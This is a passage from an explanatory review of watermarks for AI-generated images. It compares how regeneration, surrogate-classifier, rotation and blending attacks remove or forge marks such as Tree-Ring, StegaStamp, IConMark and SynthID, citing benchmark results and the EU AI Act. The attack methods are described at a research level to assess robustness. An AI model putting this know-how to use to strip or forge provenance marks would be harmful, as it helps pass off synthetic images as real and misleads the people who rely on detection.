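| Surrogate, with ordinary photographs | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Surrogate, with watermarked images only | 0.492 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.357 |

The regeneration results support the 2023 paper and in one respect go further. One pass removed Stable Signature completely, because the attacker's model rebuilds the picture with its own decoder and the mark depends on the original decoder. Tree-Ring lost more than a third of its detections. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who had found that Tree-Ring withstood regeneration, and weakens the similar finding by Saberi and colleagues. An and colleagues added the noise to a compressed version of the picture, whereas Saberi's main test added it to the pixels, so the stricter score may not explain the whole difference in results.

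StegaStamp was the strongest watermark overall, but rotating the image by 9 to 45 degrees damaged it more than any generative model did. Viewers would usually notice a photograph tilted that far, so rotation is of limited use to a forger.

A company may also want to trace a picture to the customer who made it. This is harder than detecting the mark because the detector has to read the customer's individual message correctly. In a simulated service with a million users, regenerating pictures once cut the share traced correctly to 25.8% for Tree-Ring and 76.6% for StegaStamp.

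### Where the surrogate attack fails

An and colleagues tested three versions of the surrogate attack, which differ in the pictures used to train the stand-in detector. The version modelled on the 2023 paper uses marked and unmarked pictures from the same generator. It cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 0.499 and did less than half as much damage to the pictures as regeneration, as measured on the benchmark's combined quality scale. It had practically no effect on Stable Signature or StegaStamp, even though the stand-ins recognised marked pictures almost perfectly. The stand-ins had probably learned features that the real detectors do not use.

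The benchmark paper calls this version unrealistic for proprietary generators. Every picture that such a service releases should carry the mark, so the attacker has nowhere to get unmarked ones. An attacker could get them from a model that anyone can download and run with the watermark switched off. When ImageNet photographs were used as the unmarked examples instead, the attack failed against all three watermarks. The stand-in classifier seemed to have learned to tell generated pictures from real ones, which it can do without detecting the watermark.

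This conflicts with the 2023 paper, where Saberi and colleagues report that the attack worked equally well on Tree-Ring with either kind of unmarked picture. The cause is unclear. Saberi's team searched more thoroughly for each change, which may have helped, but a thorough search should not help much if the stand-in relies on the wrong features of the pictures.

The conflict matters less in practice because the third version worked without unmarked pictures. In this version, the attacker trains the stand-in on pictures that carry two different marks, for instance from two customers of a service that gives each customer a separate mark. A service that puts the same mark on everything would not supply the two sets of pictures. This version reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate to 0.492. The benchmark therefore corrects the 2023 paper on what an attacker needs but confirms that Tree-Ring is vulnerable.

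The two teams' results on StegaStamp conflict less than they appear to. An and colleagues tried changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps out of 255, but not 12/255, the only size at which Saberi and colleagues had made the detector no better than chance. At 4/255 both teams found no effect. At 8/255 their results differ. An's team found that the detector still caught practically every marked picture at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.999, while Saberi's team had reported 0.923 in 2023. Saberi's team had adjusted the surrogate model's training to suit StegaStamp and had also attacked unmarked pictures, and either could account for the gap. The benchmark shows that StegaStamp resists surrogate attacks too small to risk visible damage, but it does not test the claim that a larger change defeats the mark.

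Even against Tree-Ring, a surrogate attack's success may depend on the image generator. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared several removal attacks, including a surrogate attack, on four generators. Only a different attack, which needs many images with the same watermark, worked consistently against Tree-Ring on all four.

### Forged marks

A watermark that survives removal attempts can still mislead people if outsiders can copy it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), therefore separates robustness (the mark survives) from security (only authorised parties can apply it). Much less of the later testing concerns security than robustness.

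In the 2023 experiments, Saberi and colleagues used each watermarking system to mark an image of noise, then blended the result into real photographs. Every detector they tested became less reliable. RivaGAN resisted the attack best, but even with a threshold strict enough to keep false positives rare, its detector still classified some forgeries as watermarked. The attacker must be able to submit a picture for marking, or at least influence what the generator produces, which a public image service may well allow.

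An and colleagues tried to add Tree-Ring's watermark to clean images with a surrogate-model attack and failed, even with the largest changes they allowed. They traced the failure to the attack's imprecision, since it alters the image's internal representation broadly and changes the watermarked part only about twice as much as the rest. This is enough to destroy an existing watermark, but forging one requires producing a specific pattern. The 2023 paper used a different method, blending, so this failure is not evidence against that method.

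Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the 2023 forgery method in *Robust Watermarks Leak*, comparing it and other existing attacks with their own on seven watermarks. They reported a 51% improvement in forgery accuracy over the state of the art. They had an interest in the older methods doing worse, and a relative gain does not measure how often the 2023 method succeeds. The 2024 study of semantic watermarks supports the broader claim that outsiders can forge marks, since it reports forging them from a single marked picture.

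### Results up to 2026

By then researchers had begun to test removal on a larger scale. Ding, An and colleagues, including Saberi, Feizi, Wen and Goldstein, described the 2024 NeurIPS contest in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. They reported that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping the quality high. In 2025 the University of Waterloo announced in *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* that its researchers' UnMarker attack could remove any AI image watermark, but it gave a success rate of only "more than 50 per cent" in tests on systems including SynthID.

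The largest benchmark is *WARP* (2026), published in the proceedings of a multimedia conference held that November. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and processed more than 2.8 million images. Their main score allows a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a limit ten times stricter than the 2024 benchmark's. No watermark withstood every attack. The DwtDct methods, which had done worst in 2023, did badly under most attacks. StegaStamp was the most robust post-hoc watermark overall, but it altered pictures more noticeably than its main competitors.

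DiffPure, the purification method that the 2023 paper had relied on, was now relatively weak, likely in part because many newer watermarks are trained to survive a wide range of distortions. Picture size probably matters too. Abud and colleagues used five datasets of different resolutions and measured the share of a watermark's bits that the detector misread, where 0.5 is chance. Purification attacks as a group caused an error of 0.172 on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels but only 0.088 on pictures of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most of the detectors shrink a large picture before reading it, which smooths away much of the attack's effect. Saberi and colleagues used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so their results may overstate the same attack's effect on a full-size photograph.

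Regeneration weakened much less on large pictures, where its error fell only from 0.371 to 0.306. Attacks that rebuilt the picture with FLUX, a generator released in 2024, were among the most destructive in the benchmark. The rebuilt pictures scored at or near the top on measures that judge a picture by itself, though they differed considerably from the originals. The general approach has become stronger since 2023, although the particular attack from that year is now dated. The 2023 theorem gave reason to expect this strengthening as denoising models improved.

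The watermarks Gaussian Shading and MaXsive held up best against regeneration. Like Tree-Ring, both put the mark into the random noise from which a generator starts, so the mark helps to shape the whole picture and a model that rebuilds the picture tends to preserve it. Abud and colleagues recommend building the mark into generation wherever possible. Adding a second watermark also left marks of this kind almost intact, whereas applying the same method a second time erased most post-hoc marks. But only whoever runs the generator can use marks built into generation, and they cannot be added to existing photographs.

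The 2023 surrogate attack trained a stand-in detector on pictures that carry a particular watermark. None of the benchmark's 34 attacks does this, so the benchmark does not test whether Gaussian Shading and MaXsive would survive the kind of attack that defeated Tree-Ring.

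## Newer watermarks and what their makers' tests show

In 2023, Saberi and colleagues set out three conditions for a robust watermark, which offer a way to judge later designs. The watermark must change the image enough to survive added noise, its pattern must be hard for an ordinary classifier to learn, and it must resist noise copied from other marked pictures.

Most of the evidence about the newer watermarks comes from their makers. A maker's test can show that a watermark survives particular edits at particular strengths, and any failure the maker reports is convincing because the maker had no wish to find one. But the maker also chooses the attacks, and someone trying to remove the watermark will look for one the maker didn't test. Some of these tests leave out the attacks that the 2023 paper introduced.

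### DREW and IConMark

The Maryland group has proposed two designs, both of which rely less on a hidden signal than the watermarks it broke. *DREW* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2024) combines a watermark with a database. It checks whether a suspect picture is an edited copy of one that a provider has on file, which is a narrower question than whether a machine made the picture.

The provider sorts its stored pictures at random into 1,024 clusters and marks every picture in a cluster with the same 100-bit key. Ten bits would be enough to identify the cluster, and the other 90 are redundancy that lets a decoder identify it even after an edit has corrupted part of the key. Given a suspect picture, the software reads the key and searches only that cluster for the stored picture with the most similar embedding, a list of numbers a neural network produces to summarise an image's content.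 If the key is too damaged to be reliable, the software searches the whole database.

Giving every picture a separate key would be simpler but more fragile. Telling a billion pictures apart takes 30 bits, which leaves only 70 of the watermark's 100 bits for redundancy. By Shannon's limit, a 100-bit code that carries 30 bits of information fails once an edit flips about 19% of its bits, while one that carries 10 can in principle survive about 32%. Long codes can approach this limit, but short ones cannot reach it.

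Searching a single cluster helps because it excludes most of the wrong pictures. Suppose ten other pictures in the database resemble the edited copy more than its original does. A search of the whole database would return one of those ten. There is about a 99% chance that none of them is in the original's cluster, in which case searching only that cluster returns the original.

The team reports gains of up to 40% on some collections and edits. On a collection of 8,000 art images, heavy cropping cut the accuracy of an ordinary search to 75%, while DREW stayed at 99%. But under diffusion purification DREW did no better than an ordinary search, to three decimal places, at every strength and on all three collections for which the paper prints full results. Purification had made the keys unreadable, so the software fell back on an ordinary search of the database every time. After the heaviest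 purification, that search, using the better of two embedding models, still found the right original for 97% of ImageNet photographs and 77% of art images.

DREW therefore does not meet the first condition, and it inherits the weaknesses of its watermark, which in these tests was mainly Adobe's TrustMark. It does better on forgery, because copying a key onto an unrelated photograph only sends the search to a particular cluster, where a stored picture must still resemble the photograph before the software reports a match. The researchers describe another attack, in which a forged key sends the search for a stolen picture to the wrong cluster. They doubt this would be practical, since attacking the embedding would be easier, and they tested neither attack. The approach also needs a provider that keeps a record of its output, so it does not cover pictures that people generate on their own computers.

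*IConMark* (Sadasivan, Saberi and Feizi, 2025) marks pictures with visible objects instead of a hidden signal. The method uses a private list of 100 objects, such as "a brass table lamp" and "a stack of old orange books". When a user requests a picture, a language model picks the nine objects that best suit the scene and adds them to the request. Later, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks a picture for each of the 100 objects, and the picture counts as marked if it contains enough of them.

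This easily meets the condition on size, because the added objects change the whole composition. The headline result is also strong. Averaged over unedited pictures and four kinds of editing, IConMark's AUROC was 95.8 out of 100 on everyday captions and 86.1 on a harder set of prompts. StegaStamp, the best existing mark in the comparison, scored about 80 on both. The detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% are much less flattering. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the percentage caught for the everyday captions and the second is for the harder prompts:

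| Edit | StegaStamp | IConMark | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 75.7 / 18.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Rotation and cropping | 1.0 / 0.6 | 51.1 / 13.2 | 51.1 / 13.6 |
| Perspective warping | 0.7 / 1.0 | 41.7 / 13.2 | 41.7 / 13.2 |
| Brightness, blur, noise, compression | 98.5 / 96.7 | 32.2 / 12.3 | 99.3 / 97.7 |
| Regeneration | 60.5 / 62.0 | 59.3 / 13.6 | 79.4 / 69.1 |

Without any attack, IConMark missed a quarter of the marked pictures in the easy set and more than four fifths in the hard one. It scored higher than StegaStamp on average only because rotation, cropping and warping reduced StegaStamp's detection to roughly chance. StegaStamp did slightly better than IConMark against regeneration on the easy set and far better on the hard one. Regeneration is the kind of attack the Maryland group became known for in this field.

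Detection rates are low because some listed objects, such as clouds, lakes and picture frames, also appear in many unmarked images, so the detector has to find many objects before it flags an image. The problem may be worse in practice, because the unmarked images in the test came from the same image generator and captions as the marked ones. A real photograph of an antique shop could contain a dozen of the listed objects.

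Because IConMark changes only the request, a provider can also add StegaStamp to the finished picture and flag it if either detector responds. The combination performs about as well as the better of the two marks against each edit, and noticeably better than both against regeneration. Its mean AUROC is 98.1 on the everyday captions and 94.0 on the harder prompts. These figures are probably slightly too high, since the researchers used the test results to choose the best pairs of thresholds. Warping a picture disables StegaStamp and leaves only IConMark, with a detection rate of 13% on the harder prompts.

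The design also depends on keeping the list of objects secret, and the paper's appendix prints it in full. That does no harm in a proof of concept, but a company whose list leaked would have to replace it and would lose confidence in every picture it had already marked. Anyone with the list could edit the objects out, or forge the mark by placing a few of them in front of a camera. Even without a leak, someone who collected a few hundred marked pictures could probably reconstruct much of the list by counting which objects recur. The paper shows four sample pictures of scenes as different as a cake and an office desk, each with nine added objects, and the detector found old red suitcases and a vintage landscape photograph in all four. The researchers did not test a surrogate attack or a forgery.

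They acknowledge a drawback for users with very specific requests. An automatic aesthetic rating rose slightly as they added more objects, but it doesn't measure whether the image matches the request, for example when someone who wanted a plain bathroom got one with suitcases in it.

### A mark that classifiers could not learn

Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) address the second condition in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. Like Tree-Ring, their method marks the random noise from which a generator starts, in this case a list of 16,384 numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. The sizes of the numbers stay random, but a code sets their signs. The code imposes nearly 16,000 hidden rules, each on the signs of three numbers at scattered positions. A rule might require, for example, that an even number of the three be negative. Someone without the key doesn't know which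 numbers are grouped, so the signs look random to them. The detector has the key, runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, and counts how many rules hold. In an unmarked picture, about half of them do.

The three researchers call a watermark "undetectable" if no efficient program without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after requesting many of them. Such a watermark can still change the picture a lot. Turning ordinary noise into noise that satisfies all the rules requires flipping a large share of the signs, so the design can also meet the condition on size.

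A surrogate attack works only if a classifier can learn to recognise the mark. Gunn and colleagues tested whether the new mark could be learned by training the same kind of stand-in classifier that the Maryland team had used, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. The classifier eventually memorised the training pictures but scored 50% on new ones, the same as guessing. Every other mark they tried was easy to learn, including Gaussian Shading, which later did well against regeneration in the *WARP* benchmark. A mark that is easy to learn can still survive a surrogate attack, as StegaStamp did in the *WAVES* tests. But the new mark met the Maryland condition in this test, which Gaussian Shading does not.

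The proof behind the watermark does not fully cover the version Gunn and colleagues tested. Tying more numbers together in each rule makes the rules harder to discover but easier to break by damaging the image. If damage flips each sign with a probability of 20%, about 61% of three-number rules still hold, which is easy to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance when there are thousands of rules. With seven numbers per rule, only about 51% hold. Gunn and colleagues used three in most experiments for robustness, though they say seven would be better for security. With three, an outsider could find a rule by brute force in about 270 million steps, which is little work for a computer. With seven, the number of steps is about 2 followed by 25 zeros. They warn that the current scheme does not guarantee undetectability against motivated adversaries. The classifier's failure is therefore good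 evidence that the watermark resists ordinary surrogate attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist a cryptanalyst.

The evidence on forgery is thinner. The makers tried to forge marks with a stand-in classifier, which worked against Tree-Ring and StegaStamp but had no effect on their own watermark, as expected from the theory. They did not report trying the 2023 method of blending in noise from a marked picture, which needs no classifier. They describe an extension that would make the scheme provably resistant to forgery, but they did not build it. Others still treat forgery as an open problem. *Reject and Report* (2026), for example, proposes an undetectable watermark designed to make forgeries evident.

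Watermark removal best shows how far a maker's test can be trusted. Gunn and colleagues ran ten types of attack, including regeneration, and found that none lowered detection below 99% without a clear loss of picture quality. A year later, *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) reported that one mild edit, of a kind Gunn and colleagues had not tested, left about half of the recovered signs wrong across more than a thousand test cases without visibly changing the pictures. The original results still stand for the ten attacks, but they did not reveal this weakness.

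### What Google disclosed about SynthID

In 2023 Feizi extended the Maryland findings to Google's watermark, SynthID, without testing it, and Google had published too little for anyone to check whether they applied. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) provided some of the missing information. SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, in which one neural network adds the signal to a finished picture and another looks for it. The Google DeepMind team chose this design so that a single detector could cover every present and future Google model, which a watermark built into one generator could not do.

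Their threat model covers removing and forging marks, the two aims that concerned the Maryland group, as well as theft of the model, extraction of secret keys and tampering with the message inside the mark. It also lists surrogate models and regeneration as attack methods. The danger depends on the attacker's access. Someone who has both the original and marked versions of a picture, or who can query the detector without limit, has a much easier task. Google can prevent both kinds of access while it runs the system internally. It has less control over SynthID-O, a variant it offers to partners, because those companies can see a picture before and after marking.

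Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They trained the mark to depend on each picture's content, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. This addresses the Maryland condition on copied noise. They also considered storing fingerprints of generated pictures and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint, which would guard against forgery much as DREW's database does. They claim robustness to regeneration only by weak, off-the-shelf models, and they give no success rate for any attack in their security discussion.

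The published tests of SynthID-O cover everyday edits to marked pictures. The team applied 30 edits, including crops, filters, compression and combinations of these, to 10,000 photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 99.98% of marked pictures when the edits were applied at random strengths and 99.72% at the most severe settings. The best competitor caught 90.6% and 83.4%. Human raters found the fewest visible flaws in SynthID-O's pictures and the most in StegaStamp's.

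This is an impressive result for the purpose Google described in 2023, which was recognising pictures after people have resized and recoloured them. It does not show that SynthID can withstand the Maryland attacks, and the paper cites the 2023 study only in passing. The condition on size also conflicts with Google's priorities. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a more visible mark would be more robust, but teams that build image generators will not accept a loss of quality. Gowal's group therefore tuned SynthID until coworkers comparing marked and unmarked images side by side could barely do better than chance. On whether a classifier can learn the mark, Gunn and colleagues point out that no post-hoc mark can be undetectable in their sense without further assumptions, because anyone who has the original can tell that the marked copy differs. SynthID's protection on this point depends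 on keeping attackers from getting the originals or access to the detector.

Outside tests suggest that this protection is limited. *MarkNull* (2026) describes several attacks on 20 pictures from one of Google's generators, with Google's Gemini assistant used to check for the mark afterwards. SynthID withstood one attack but failed badly against stronger ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate, but enough to show that removal is possible. The University of Waterloo had reported partial success against SynthID the year before. The *MarkNull* pictures carried the mark that Google uses in its products, whereas the published robustness figures are for the partner variant.

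Google can retrain its detector as attacks appear, but it cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation. If an attack exploits a weakness in how SynthID adds its signal, every picture already marked remains vulnerable to that attack.

### Watermarks in use

Deployment continued despite the criticism. Gowal and colleagues report that by October 2025, SynthID was marking all of Google's AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, though only trusted testers could use the verification service. They describe SynthID as the first system to mark generated content consistently at that scale and to disclose the result to users.

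Other companies had done less. Meta and Microsoft had published watermarking models that anyone could use, but Meta had no public service for checking pictures. OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for its DALL-E 3 generator but had not released it. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion generators, had adopted older methods from the same family as DwtDct, one of the weakest marks in the 2023 experiments. Google's researchers note that use of Stability's mark is hard to track. People can also run Stable Diffusion themselves and leave the watermark out.

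Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also makes marking a legal duty. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. No existing mark is known to withstand every attack, so on that wording a provider is not automatically in breach if its mark survives everyday edits but a determined attacker can defeat it.
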